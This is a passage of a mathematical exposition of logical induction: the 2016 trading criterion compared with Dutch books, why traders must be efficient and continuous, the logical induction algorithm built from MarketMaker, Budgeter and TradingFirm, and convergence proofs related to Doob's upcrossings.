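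Hacking's test also left such cases open, but only the person's own reasoning could close them, so someone who never drew an inference could hardly ever suffer a sure loss. In the 2016 definition, the deductive process rules out worlds whether or not the reasoner pays attention, so she can't avoid exploitation by not drawing inferences.

The difference in the row on time makes the new test harder to pass in one respect. A person can pass the classical test even if their price for φ moves back and forth between 40 and 55 cents forever, but under the new test a trader can profit from every swing. Philosophers have studied Dutch books that extend over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes one with three wagers, the third offered later than the others, in which the person loses 2 cents in every case. That Dutch book is a finite set of bets with a small sure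 loss, whereas a trader under the 2016 criterion may trade forever and must gain without limit to exploit the market.

The 2016 criterion is more lenient than the classical Dutch book test in one way and stricter in another. A reasoner who makes a million-dollar mistake and then reforms fails the classical test but can still satisfy the criterion. A market that always prices an independent sentence at zero breaks no law of probability, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it, because the reasoner breaks even if the sentence is false. But a trader can exploit this market by taking one free share a day, since its net worth is never below zero and after n days is n dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true. Shimony's requirement, which is stricter than the classical test, would also forbid this price. The 2016 criterion also rules out a price that approaches zero without ever reaching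 it, because the trader with $1 to spend could exploit it.

The new criterion can fairly be called weaker than the classical one in one respect, because it doesn't require a reasoner's logical knowledge to be complete. It isn't weaker overall, since some prices that pass the classical test fail the new one.

### What the market picture leaves out

The criterion considers each efficient trading program separately, based on how it would have done against the same list of prices. These traders need not exist, and they do not trade with one another. However much a trader buys, the day's price does not change unless the method for computing prices takes that trader into account. The definition of a logical inductor does not specify where the prices come from, unlike the market of Kelly bettors, where the price came from the bettors' beliefs and wealth.

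The reasoner buys and sells at the same price, without fees. She can't refuse a trade, and neither she nor a trader can go bankrupt. Unlike Ville's gambler, a trader has no starting sum to stay within. It may borrow whatever it needs, provided that its possible losses stay below some fixed limit over all time.

Money also earns no interest. If it earned 3% a year, a dollar due in a hundred years would be worth about 5 cents today, and a share of a theorem that nobody will prove for a century would sell for about that much, even if everyone were certain of the theorem. The price would then depend on both the chance that a sentence is true and the time until its proof. Without interest, a trader loses nothing by waiting, so a low price on a certain theorem is a mistake however far away the proof is. The absence of interest also removes one objection to reading prices as beliefs, that people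 would pay very little for a share that never pays out, because a share of an independent sentence keeps its full value in the worlds where the sentence is true.

Finally, a trader can buy any number of shares at the posted price. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 1 − 1/n² dollars on day n, so that the price is 99 cents on day 10 and 99.99 cents on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day gains less than $1.65 in total, because the sum of 1/n² is finite. But another trader can buy n² shares on day n and gain a dollar every day. This trader can lose only a limited amount before "1 + 1 = 2" is proved, so it exploits the market even though the price approaches $1.

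## Why traders must be efficiently computable and continuous

If traders had unlimited computing time, or if their orders could jump from buying to selling at some price, no computable market would satisfy the criterion. Sentences about the market's own prices, like the one behind Sawin and Demski's result, show both facts. For each day n, Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence χ<sub>n</sub> that is equivalent to

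"the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n is below 50 cents"

Peano arithmetic can prove or disprove each of these sentences, because it can prove what price the market's program outputs and whether that price is below 50 cents. If it is, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. Either way, the price is wrong by at least 50 cents.

### Traders with unlimited computing time

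Suppose a trader may use any program, however slow. On day n it runs the market's program to compute the price of χ<sub>n</sub>, which determines whether χ<sub>n</sub> is true. It then buys one share if χ<sub>n</sub> is true and sells one if it is false.

| Price of χ<sub>n</sub> | χ<sub>n</sub> | Trade | Possible loss until a proof appears | Gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | true | buy 1 share | 30 cents | 70 cents |
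| 49 cents | true | buy 1 share | 49 cents | 51 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sell 1 share | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 90 cents | false | sell 1 share | 10 cents | 90 cents |

Each trade risks at most 50 cents and eventually gains at least 50 cents. The trader waits until all plausible worlds agree about the sentence, then trades again on that day's sentence. After k such trades have settled, its net worth is at least k/2 dollars, minus at most 50 cents for a trade still open, so it exploits the market.

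Continuity does not protect the market here. The trader has already calculated the price, so its order is a constant "buy one share" or "sell one share" rather than a formula that depends on the price, and a constant order is continuous.

The argument applies to any computable market for a theory that can describe computations, as Peano arithmetic can. It does not apply to prices that no program can compute, because the trader needs to run a program that computes them. A reasoner with a device that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop could avoid exploitation by every computable trader. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do what this device does.

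The same argument shows that no logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can compute all its prices in polynomial time. Suppose a program could find the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The trader could then run that program within its own time limit. It would also have to check whether its last trade had settled. This might take very long, but the trader could spend just n steps on the check on day n and postpone its next trade until the check finished. A check that needs k steps would finish by day k at the latest. The criterion sets no deadline for profits, so the trader could exploit the market despite these delays.

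A reasoner who meets the criterion must therefore have more computing time than the traders who test her. In the classical Dutch book argument, the bookie doesn't need to know more about the facts than the person he bets against, but here the traders act as the bookies and must be weaker than the reasoner. A reasoner who works in polynomial time fails the criterion however well she reasons, so one could only hold her to a version with slower traders.

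### The choice of polynomial time

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because polynomial-time procedures are easy to combine, but they do not treat it as essential. For example, suppose a calculation takes n² steps on day n, and a trader repeats it for every day so far. The total is at most n × n² = n³ steps, which exceeds a limit of n² but is still polynomial. Likewise, a program that writes the nth sentence of a sequence in n² steps can write the sentence in position n² in n⁴ steps. A trader can therefore work through a sequence much faster than one sentence a day and remain efficient.

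With a stricter limit on traders, the reasoner would need less time but could miss more patterns. If traders had only n² steps, she might keep charging 50 cents for sentences in a sequence whose pattern takes n³ steps to detect. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a market tested only by linear-time traders would lack some of the properties they prove, although it would be constructed the same way.

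Allowing traders more computing time would make the prices better but the reasoner slower. With 3<sup>n</sup> steps on day n, for large enough n, a trader could compute the digit of pi at position 2<sup>n</sup>. The trader could then exploit a price of 10 cents for "this digit is a 7", so the price would have to approach $1 or zero, depending on the digit. But traders could also run any market program that finished comfortably within the new limit, and use the sentences χ<sub>n</sub> to exploit it. The reasoner would therefore still need more computing time than the traders, however high the limit.

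### A rule that jumps at 50 cents

Now suppose that traders have to work in polynomial time but their orders may jump. A trader can write this rule for day n:

"buy one share of χ<sub>n</sub> if its price is below 50 cents, and sell one share otherwise"

The trader can write the rule very quickly because it doesn't need to calculate the price. The rule takes effect only after the market has set the price. The resulting trades are the same as before, and if the trader again waits for each one to settle, it exploits the market. The market cannot prevent this by choosing a different price, just as no forecast could succeed in Dawid's example, where it rained after every forecast below 50% and stayed dry after the others.

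To profit from χ<sub>n</sub>, a trader has to buy when the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise. It could do this by calculating the price in advance or by using a rule that switches from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. The criterion needs both restrictions because the time limit rules out the first method and continuity rules out the second.

As in defensive forecasting, if a trader's order changes continuously with the price, and the trader would buy at one price and sell at another, then at some price in between the trader would do neither.

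### Formulas without jumps

Traders write their orders as formulas that Garrabrant and colleagues call expressible features. These formulas allow addition, multiplication and the maximum of two numbers, but replace ordinary division with a "safe reciprocal", 1/max(1, a). Ordinary division could make an order jump, since 1/x is undefined at x = 0 and becomes enormous when x is just above 0. The safe reciprocal always lies between 0 and 1, and a trader can still use it to divide by any quantity that never falls below some known positive number. For example, if the price b never falls below 10 cents, then a/b equals 10a/max(1, 10b). When a is 20 cents and b is 40 cents, this gives 2/4 = 0.5.

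A formula can also name intermediate results, which helps a trader stay within its time limit. Suppose a trader's formula for its holdings each day uses the previous day's formula twice. Written out in full, the formula for day 30 would contain over 500 million copies of the day 1 formula. If the trader names each day's result, the formula grows by only about one line a day.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact list of operations somewhat arbitrary. They needed formulas that are continuous, that a program can write quickly, and that can pick out many kinds of mispricing. They could not allow every continuous function, because no program can list them all.

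Traders often want to act when one number exceeds another, and a plain yes-or-no test would jump. The continuous threshold indicator replaces that test with a ramp of width δ:

| Case | Ind<sub>δ</sub>(x > y) |
|---|---|
| x is at most y | 0 |
| x is between y and y + δ | (x − y)/δ |
| x is above y + δ | 1 |

The continuous indicator for x > y is positive only when x is greater than y. A trader can build it from the permitted operations as min(1, max(0, (x − y)/δ)), where min(a, b) is −max(−a, −b). The indicator for x < y is the same with x and y swapped.

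### A smoothed rule for χ<sub>n</sub>

With a ramp 2 cents wide on each side of 50 cents, and p for the price of χ<sub>n</sub> in dollars, the trader's order becomes

S(p) = Ind<sub>0.02</sub>(p < 0.50) − Ind<sub>0.02</sub>(p > 0.50)

At 49 cents, for example, the first indicator is (0.50 − 0.49)/0.02 = 0.5 and the second is zero, so the trader buys half a share. The sentence is true at that price, so the half share gains 0.5 × 51 = 25.5 cents.

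| Price | Order | χ<sub>n</sub> | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 cents | buy 1 share | true | 53 cents |
| 49 cents | buy 0.5 of a share | true | 25.5 cents |
| 49.9 cents | buy 0.05 of a share | true | 2.5 cents |
| 50 cents | none | false | 0 |
| 50.5 cents | sell 0.25 of a share | false | 12.6 cents |
| 53 cents | sell 1 share | false | 53 cents |

The trader still makes money at every price except 50 cents, but its gain shrinks to zero as the price approaches 50 cents. If the prices approach 50 cents quickly enough, its total gain over all days stays finite.

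The price can't be exactly 50 cents every day, because all the sentences would then be false, and a trader could sell one share, wait for the proof, sell another, and gain 50 cents each time. If the price were always slightly below 50 cents, all the sentences would be true, and a buyer could profit in the same way. The price must sometimes be just below 50 cents and sometimes at or just above it, in an order that no efficient trader can predict well enough to profit.

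Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the sentence for day n is "my price on day n is below 80 cents", every logical inductor's price for that sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The same holds for any threshold strictly between zero and $1. For such prices to look fair, the sentences must seem true about 80% of the time. The proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it settles there.

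"Logical Induction" compares the market to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks her what probability she gives to this claim: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If she becomes confident that the claim is true, her probability rises above 80%, which would make the claim false. If she becomes confident that it is false, her probability drops below 80%, which would make it true. As 10 a.m. approaches, these shifts push her probability so close to 80% that she cannot tell whether the scanner will read it as below 80%.

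### A limit on bettors or a device for finding prices?

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as limited precision. On this view, a trader can see the prices, but some price changes are too small to affect its trades. This is plausible for a person reading a dial, and it explains why the trader in the table can't take full advantage of a price of 49.9 cents.

However, the definition allows traders almost any precision. A formula can start with 2 and square the result on each line, which gives 2<sup>1024</sup> on the eleventh line. A trader can multiply a price difference by this number to make its ramp narrower than 10<sup>−308</sup> dollars. A limit on computing time also does not explain why traders cannot jump. Prices are exact fractions, and unless a fraction is extremely long, a program needs only a few steps to compare it with one half.

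Traders must be continuous mainly to ensure that there are prices at which they cannot gain. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that something like continuity is unavoidable if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself. The definition requires a trader's orders to be continuous in the prices of every day so far, but their existence proof needs continuity only in the current day's prices, because earlier prices can no longer change.

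They also suggest other ways to define a trader, two of which make the restriction look more natural. In one, a trader may specify a range of orders it would accept at a given price. At exactly 50 cents, a trader who buys below that price and sells above it could accept any order from buying one share to selling one share, and the market could choose no trade. This suits an ordinary bettor who gives a sentence a probability of 50%, since she expects neither gain nor loss at that price. It suits a trader in χ<sub>n</sub> less well, because at exactly 50 cents the sentence is false and selling is certain to make money.

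In the other version, traders never see the prices. They can only draw "true" or "false" at random, with a chance of "true" equal to the price. Suppose a trader makes three draws and buys if at least two are "false". At price p, the chance that it buys is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

which changes smoothly with p. More draws make the change steeper, but no fixed number of draws produces a jump. With 10,000 draws, the trader's estimate of a price near 50 cents would typically be off by about half a cent. Here continuity follows from the way traders get their information, and the time limit also restricts their precision, because each draw takes time.

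Continuity in the 2016 definition is better understood as a way to secure stable prices than as a fact about bettors. It weakens the test only slightly, since a trader whose orders change steeply but continuously with price can do nearly everything that a trader whose orders jump can do. A continuous trader cannot exploit an error like the one on χ<sub>n</sub>, where the truth depends on which side of a threshold the price falls, however small the margin. Every reasoner who posts a price for χ<sub>n</sub> makes that error, so a test that counted it would fail good and bad reasoners alike.

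## The algorithm that meets the criterion

For every deductive process, some program produces a market that meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by constructing such a program, the logical induction algorithm (LIA). Each day, LIA merges the orders of many trading programs into one large order, then searches for prices at which that order can gain almost nothing.

The program has three parts. MarketMaker takes one trader's strategy for the day and finds the prices. Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose. TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders, each on a budget, into a single trader that exploits the market if any of them does.

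### Prices at which one trader cannot gain

Suppose a strategy trades only one sentence and orders s(p) shares when today's price is p. MarketMaker relies on a rule for adjusting the price:

fix(p) = max(0, min(1, p + s(p)))

The rule raises a price at which the trader would buy and lowers a price at which it would sell, but always keeps the price between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but it does no harm because the proof uses only the direction of the change.

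Suppose that p is a fixed point, so fix(p) = p. If the trader buys at this price, p + s(p) is greater than p, so the rule can return p only if the cap at $1 removes the whole increase, which means the price is $1. By the same reasoning, the trader sells only if the price is zero. A share bought for $1 never pays more than $1, and a share sold for nothing brings in no money, so the trader cannot gain whether the sentence is true or false. These are the three cases of defensive forecasting for one event: no trade, a price of $1, or a price of zero.

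When a strategy trades k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. Write V for such a list and T(V)[φ] for the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at those prices. The rule becomes

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ]))

By Brouwer's fixed point theorem (1911), every continuous function from such a cube to itself has at least one fixed point. Both conditions are necessary. Adding 1 to a number is continuous, but it takes numbers out of the range from 0 to 1 and has no fixed point. A function that sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero stays in the range, but it jumps at 50 cents and has no fixed point either. The adjustment rule is this function for the trader who buys one share of χ<sub>n</sub> when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise.

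Permitted strategies are continuous, and the caps keep every price between $0 and $1, so Brouwer's theorem applies. At the fixed point, the trader buys sentences only at $1 and sells them only at $0. Its order is therefore worth $0 or less in every world, even in worlds where both φ and not-φ are true. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the fixed point lemma.

### Two traders and one sentence

Suppose one trader thinks a sentence is worth 80 cents and orders 4(0.8 − p) shares at price p. Another thinks it is worth 50 cents and orders 2(0.5 − p) shares. Together they order

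4(0.8 − p) + 2(0.5 − p) = 4.2 − 6p

shares, which is zero at a price of 70 cents. At that price the two orders cancel, so one trader in effect buys from the other:

| | 80-cent trader | 50-cent trader |
|---|---|---|
| Order at 70 cents | buy 0.4 of a share | sell 0.4 of a share |
| Result if the sentence is true | gains 12 cents | loses 12 cents |
| Result if the sentence is false | loses 28 cents | gains 28 cents |

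The price is closer to 80 cents than to 50 because the 80-cent trader orders twice as many shares for each cent of difference.

A trader with no opinion about the sentence can still help set prices. Let q be the price of the sentence's negation, and add an arbitrageur that orders 1 − p − q shares of each. It buys both when their prices add up to less than $1 and sells both when they add up to more. If the arbitrageur were alone in the market, any two prices adding up to $1 would be a fixed point. With all three traders, the only fixed point is 70 cents for the sentence and 30 cents for its negation, even though none of them has a view about the negation.

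The arbitrageur's order for one sentence depends on the price of another, which economists call cross-elasticity of demand. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes this as a quirk of the framework, since one could instead leave such dependence to the market's own dynamics. Because of this dependence, MarketMaker has to find all the day's prices at once.

### From a fixed point to a list of fractions

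Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but doesn't show how to find them, and repeating the adjustment may not work. With the 80-cent and 50-cent traders, a starting price of 60 cents leads to an order for 0.6 of a share, so the rule moves the price to $1. The price then alternates between zero and $1 forever, never reaching the suitable price of 70 cents.

MarketMaker uses brute force instead, testing possible lists of fractional prices in turn until one passes. The test cannot require an exact fixed point, because prices must be fractions of whole numbers and the fixed point may not be one. For example, a trader who orders 1 − 2p² shares at price p makes no trade only when p is 1/√2, which is irrational.

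On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the order gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in every world. For the trader who orders 1 − 2p² shares, a price of 71 cents is acceptable up to day 7, and 70.7 cents up to day 13. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, explains the approximation slightly differently, saying that the trader is guaranteed to buy only at prices above 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. The condition in the proof is looser, because it lets this trader buy at 70.7 cents, where it orders only about 0.0003 of a share and its gain stays within the limit.

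The search always ends. Because the order is continuous, a small change in prices changes its possible gains only slightly. All price lists sufficiently close to the fixed point therefore pass the test, and some of them consist of fractions.

If a trader faces MarketMaker's prices every day, its total gain after n days is at most

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2<sup>−n</sup> < 1

dollars in every world. A trader whose net worth never reaches $1 does not exploit the market, so MarketMaker can protect a market against any one trader whose strategies a program can compute. It needs no theorems to do this, since the limit holds in every world, plausible or not.

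### Budgets

If MarketMaker receives only the sum of all the traders' orders, a single trader can still exploit the market. Suppose the 80-cent and 50-cent traders trade a new sentence each day, and each one is true and enters the database before the next day. MarketMaker sets the price at 70 cents every day, where their orders cancel. The 80-cent trader gains 12 cents a day and the other loses 12 cents, so their combined gain is always zero. But the 80-cent trader's own gains grow without limit while it never has more than 28 cents at stake, so it exploits the market.

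Budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. If the 50-cent trader has a budget of $3, it runs out of money after 25 days. Only the 80-cent trader is then left, so the price moves to 80 cents and the steady gains stop.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and modifies the trader's orders. Let N(W) be the trader's net worth in world W from its trades before today, and L(W) the amount that today's order would lose in W. The trader has b + N(W) dollars left in that world. Budgeter multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all worlds plausible today, of

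1 / max(1, L(W)/(b + N(W)))

This factor is 1 if the trader can afford the loss and less than 1 if it cannot. For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has already paid 60 cents for a share of φ and now wants two shares of an unrelated sentence ψ at 50 cents each:

| φ | ψ | Money left before the order | Result of the order | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1.40 | gains $1 | 1 |
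| true | false | $1.40 | loses $1 | 1 |
| false | true | $0.40 | gains $1 | 1 |
| false | false | $0.40 | loses $1 | 0.4 |

The smallest factor is 0.4, so the trader gets 0.8 of a share for 40 cents. In the worst world it has then lost exactly $1.

Budgeter scales the order down, since cancelling it would break the rule against jumps. The trader in the table can afford two shares of ψ at up to 20 cents each. If Budgeter cancelled any order that exceeded the budget, the order would drop from two shares to none as the price passed 20 cents. With scaling, the order shrinks gradually as the price rises above that point, and the trader never spends more than 40 cents. The scaling formula uses the safe reciprocal, so the scaled order is still a permitted strategy.

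Budgeter also stops a trader for good after any day on which the trader's original orders would have left it b dollars or more in debt in some plausible world, so a scaled order is always the trader's last. Without scaling, the trader in the table would have been $1.60 down in the last row, so it makes no further trades, even if a theorem later rules that row out. No budgeted trader ever loses more than b dollars, because its losses are below b before the scaled order, that order can bring them to b at most, and the trader then stops trading.

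Despite this strictness, Budgeter never changes the orders of a trader that exploits the market if b is large enough. Such a trader's losses have a finite limit over all days and plausible worlds, and b only has to be greater than that limit. The earlier trader who buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day is down by at most $4.50 before the proof appears on day 10. With a budget of $5 it trades as before, but with a budget of $4 it has to stop after eight purchases and never gains more than $4. No single budget is large enough for every trader, so TradingFirm uses every budget.

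### One firm for all efficient traders

TradingFirm uses a list of all efficiently computable traders, built from every pair of a program and a polynomial f. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, that is the trader's order, and otherwise the trader makes no trade. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears with a polynomial that gives it enough time. The polynomials are needed because no algorithm can decide which programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm can't pick those programs out of a list of all programs.

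The trader in position k joins on day k, so the firm has at most n traders on day n. Starting late changes a trader's net worth by only a bounded amount, so a trader that would exploit the market still does.

For each trader k and each whole-dollar budget b, the firm includes a copy of the trader with that budget and scales the copy's orders by 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. There are infinitely many budgets, but the firm can write its order as a finite formula. On any day, it can calculate an amount greater than any of its traders could have lost so far. All copies of a trader with budgets above that amount place the same order, so the firm can add up their weights in one step.

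A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so with its weight it costs the firm at most b × 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. The weights 2<sup>−k</sup> for all the traders add up to 1, and

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2

so the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2 in any plausible world. If some copy has a net worth of N, the firm's net worth is at least

2<sup>−(k+b)</sup> N − 2

All the other copies together could have lost at most $2. If N has no upper limit, neither does the firm's net worth. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its copies does too, and so does the firm.

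### The contradiction

LIA sets each day's prices by running MarketMaker against the firm:

LIA<sub>n</sub> = MarketMaker<sub>n</sub>(TradingFirm<sub>n</sub>(LIA<sub>≤n−1</sub>), LIA<sub>≤n−1</sub>)

Here LIA<sub>≤n−1</sub> is the record of all earlier prices. The firm uses it to compute how much its traders have left and to construct a formula for today's order. MarketMaker then finds today's prices and adds them to the record. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* presents the algorithm as a mutual recursion, in which each day's order depends on earlier prices and determines that day's prices.

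If an efficient trader exploited this market, the firm would exploit it too, and the firm's net worth would have no upper limit. But MarketMaker keeps that net worth below $1 in every world, so no efficient trader can exploit the market, and LIA meets the criterion. The firm is not an efficient trader and doesn't have to be, because MarketMaker can limit the net worth of any trader whose strategies it can compute.

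The same inequalities limit how much each trader can gain. Since 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>N − 2 is less than 1, N is less than 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars. For the trader in position 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. For a trader in position 1,000, it is more than 10<sup>301</sup> dollars. The criterion requires only that the limit be finite, so the proof holds even if a trader makes an enormous amount before the prices improve.

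Theorems affect the prices only through the traders and their budgets. While a sentence is unproved, both buyers and sellers use up part of their budgets. Once the sentence enters the database, buying it at any price up to $1 carries no risk. Anyone who sells it below $1 loses money in every plausible world and eventually has to stop. The buyers then push the price toward $1, though not necessarily on the day the theorem appears. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this requires very little information. If LIA's theorem prover numbers the basic sentences, LIA receives only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", with no indication of what the numbers stand for.

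### What the search costs

LIA is impractical to run. If the firm trades 50 sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents, it already has more than 10<sup>100</sup> lists of prices to choose from, and later days require much finer prices. Budgeter also has to check every plausible assignment of truth values to those sentences.

The list of traders is a further obstacle. If TradingFirm lists programs in order of length, roughly 2<sup>100</sup> programs come before a typical program 100 bits long. That program would join around day 10<sup>30</sup>, with a weight so small that it would need an astronomical profit to affect the firm. Someone who knew which traders were useful could put them at the top of the list, but the proof doesn't show how to choose the order. Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "abysmal", and also "underspecified" because it depends on the order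 in which the program lists traders and fractions. No program can compute in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem.

"Logical Induction" suggests that a smaller version of the algorithm might be useful. One could choose a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, and replace the exhaustive search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. Whether the resulting prices would respect logical patterns is left as an open empirical question.

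One variant avoids the search by assuming a bounded reflective oracle. This is the device that Kusum studies for programs that predict one another, restricted to programs with limited running time. The market is a randomised program that draws a trader and a budget, with probability about 2<sup>−b</sup> for a budget of b. The trader outputs a statement, and the market returns its own probabilities given that the statement is true. This definition is circular because it includes the market's probabilities, and the oracle supplies probabilities that satisfy it.

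Trades in the variant are equivalent to buying shares. If the market gives a statement a probability of 40%, a trader who stakes $1 on it receives $2.50 if it is true and nothing otherwise, the same as if they had bought 2.5 shares at 40 cents each. But a trader can't lose more than $1 a day, and some of the traders in the 2016 proofs exceed that limit. The proposal contains a conjecture, but no proof, that traders who stay within the limit could replace them in the proofs. The calculation also still takes a lot of computation, because the oracle now has to find the fixed point that MarketMaker found by search.

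## Convergence and coherence, proved by constructing traders

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit, and these limits obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove both results from the criterion alone, so both hold for LIA and every other market that meets it. They prove most of their theorems about logical inductors in the same way. They assume that the prices lack some good property, then construct an efficient trader that would exploit them. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must have the property.

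The idea behind these proofs is that anyone who can spot a pattern in polynomial time can also trade on it. Turning a pattern into a valid trader takes several steps:

1. Suppose that a logical inductor lacks the property.
2. Find a mispricing that would then recur forever without shrinking to nothing.
3. Write a trading rule that profits each time.
4. Replace every jump in the rule with a ramp.
5. Limit what the trader can lose, usually by limiting how much it holds at once.
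6. Check that a program can write each day's order in polynomial time.
7. Check that net worth, over all days and plausible worlds, has a lower limit and no upper limit.

The proof only has to show that a suitable trader exists, so the trader's program may contain constants that nobody would know how to find, such as the mispriced sentence or the day the mispricing starts. The criterion applies to every efficient trader, including those whose constants happen to be right.

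### A price that never settles

The convergence theorem states that for every sentence φ, the price P<sub>n</sub>(φ) approaches a limit as n grows. The limit is written P<sub>∞</sub>(φ).

Suppose the price of a share in φ has no limit. Because the price stays between zero and $1, it must move back and forth between two separate levels forever. Say it falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents. The sale cancels the purchase, so each cycle gains at least 20 cents whether φ is true, false or independent.

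This trader's rule jumps at 40 and 60 cents, and ramps can fix that. Its risk needs more care. One might let it buy a share on every day when the price is low and sell one on every day when the price is high. But the trader has no control over how long the price stays low. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market in which it buys 10 shares before it can sell any, then 100, then 1,000. At 39 cents to buy and 61 cents to sell, its net worth looks like this:

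| Shares in the batch | Net worth before selling, if φ is false | Net worth after selling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$3.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 | −$36.80 | $24.20 |
| 1,000 | −$365.80 | $244.20 |

Every batch makes a profit, but the possible loss grows from batch to batch. If the batches keep growing, the trader's net worth has no lower bound, so the trader does not exploit the market.

The remedy is to have the trader keep track of its holdings and never own more than one share. Let h be the number of shares it holds at the start of the day and p the day's price in dollars. Using the ramps from the continuous threshold indicator, its order is

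(1 − h) · Ind<sub>0.05</sub>(p < 0.45) − h · Ind<sub>0.05</sub>(p > 0.55)

The first term buys a fraction of what the trader still lacks, and the second sells a fraction of what it has. Buying starts just below 45 cents and is complete at 40, while selling starts just above 55 cents and is complete at 60. One cycle might go as follows:

| Price | Order | Shares held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
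|---|---|---|---|
| 42 cents | buy 0.6 | 0.6 | −25.2 cents |
| 39 cents | buy 0.4 | 1 | −40.8 cents |
| 50 cents | none | 1 | −40.8 cents |
| 58 cents | sell 0.6 | 0.4 | −6.0 cents |
| 61 cents | sell 0.4 | 0 | 18.4 cents |

To check the two bounds, compare every trade with one at 50 cents. The trader pays at most 45 cents a share and receives at least 55, so it does at least 5 cents better on each share it buys or sells. If V is the total number of shares it has traded so far, counting purchases and sales, then

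cash ≥ 0.05V − 0.50h

in dollars. Since h is never more than 1, cash never falls below −50 cents. The shares it holds cannot be worth less than nothing, so its net worth never falls below −50 cents either.

The trader's holdings reach exactly one share whenever the price drops below 40 cents and return to zero whenever it rises above 60 cents. Each cycle therefore adds at least 2 to V and at least 10 cents to the guaranteed gain. Smoothing has halved the original gain of 20 cents per cycle, though narrower ramps would recover most of the loss. As the cycles continue, the trader's net worth grows without limit.

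The trader can name each day's holdings, so by Garrabrant and colleagues' count it needs only 3n + 2 lines of definitions for day n, which a program can write in polynomial time. The trader is therefore efficient. Since it also exploits the market, the market cannot be a logical inductor.

The trader's profit comes entirely from changes in the price of φ, so its net worth grows in every world, plausible or not. The argument uses no theorem about φ, so the price must converge even if φ is independent and the deductive process never decides it.

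For LIA, the limit on each trader's gains also limits the number of swings. Suppose this trader is in position 10 on the firm's list and makes no trades before day 10. It never loses as much as $1, so a budget of $1 leaves its orders unchanged, and its gains stay below 3 × 2<sup>11</sup> = $6,144. Since the trader gains 10 cents a cycle, the price can complete fewer than 61,440 cycles after that day.

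### Doob's upcrossings

Joseph Doob used the same trade to prove that martingales converge. A process is usually said to make an upcrossing when it is at or below some lower level and later at or above some higher level (Leike and Hutter, 2014, *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*). Doob's inequality, in his 1953 book, implies that a martingale that is never negative has a finite expected number of upcrossings.

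Suppose a share's price is a martingale, and a gambler buys one share when the price is at most 40 cents, sells it once the price is at least 60, and repeats. Each such rise, called an upcrossing, earns him at least 20 cents, and he can lose at most 40 cents on a share he has not yet sold. After U upcrossings, his profit is therefore at least 20U − 40 cents. His average profit is zero because the game is fair, so the average number of upcrossings is at most 2. This bound holds however long he plays, so the probability of infinitely many upcrossings is zero.

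Assuming that the gambler reinvests everything gives a different bound. His capital grows by at least half with each upcrossing, so ten upcrossings multiply it by more than 57. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ten or more is below 2%. Leike and Hutter credit Lester Dubins with the general result that the probability of many upcrossings falls exponentially with their number, which he proved in 1962. They apply it to a person who uses Bayes' theorem to update her belief in a hypothesis as evidence comes in. Her probability is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it is unlikely to swing back and forth by a large amount many times.

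Doob assumes that the prices are fair and concludes that they converge with probability 1. The convergence theorem for logical inductors involves no random process. It assumes that no efficient trader exploits the prices, instead of assuming that they are fair, and its conclusion has no exceptions, even of probability zero. *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* (Shafer, Vovk and Takemura, 2009) also uses a betting game in which nobody supplies probabilities for the outcomes. Under the usual form of Lévy's law, a person who gradually learns everything that determines whether an event happens will become certain of the answer. This does not carry over to independent sentences, because no number of theorems determines them, and a logical inductor's prices for them converge to values strictly between $0 and $1.

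Convergence still allows a price to swing forever, provided the swings shrink. Leike and Hutter construct martingales that move between 1 − f(m) and 1 + f(m), where m counts the upcrossings. If f(1) + f(2) + … is at most 0.05, the swings continue forever with a probability of at least 90%.

The size of the swings matters for a logical inductor as well, so the criterion rules out some prices that converge. Suppose that from day 3 onwards a price is 1/n dollars below 50 cents on odd days and 1/n dollars above 50 cents on even days. It converges to 50 cents. But a trader who buys a share every odd day and sells it the next day gains 1/n + 1/(n + 1) dollars each time. The trader's total gain grows without limit while it never holds more than one share, so it exploits the market.

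### When profits arrive late

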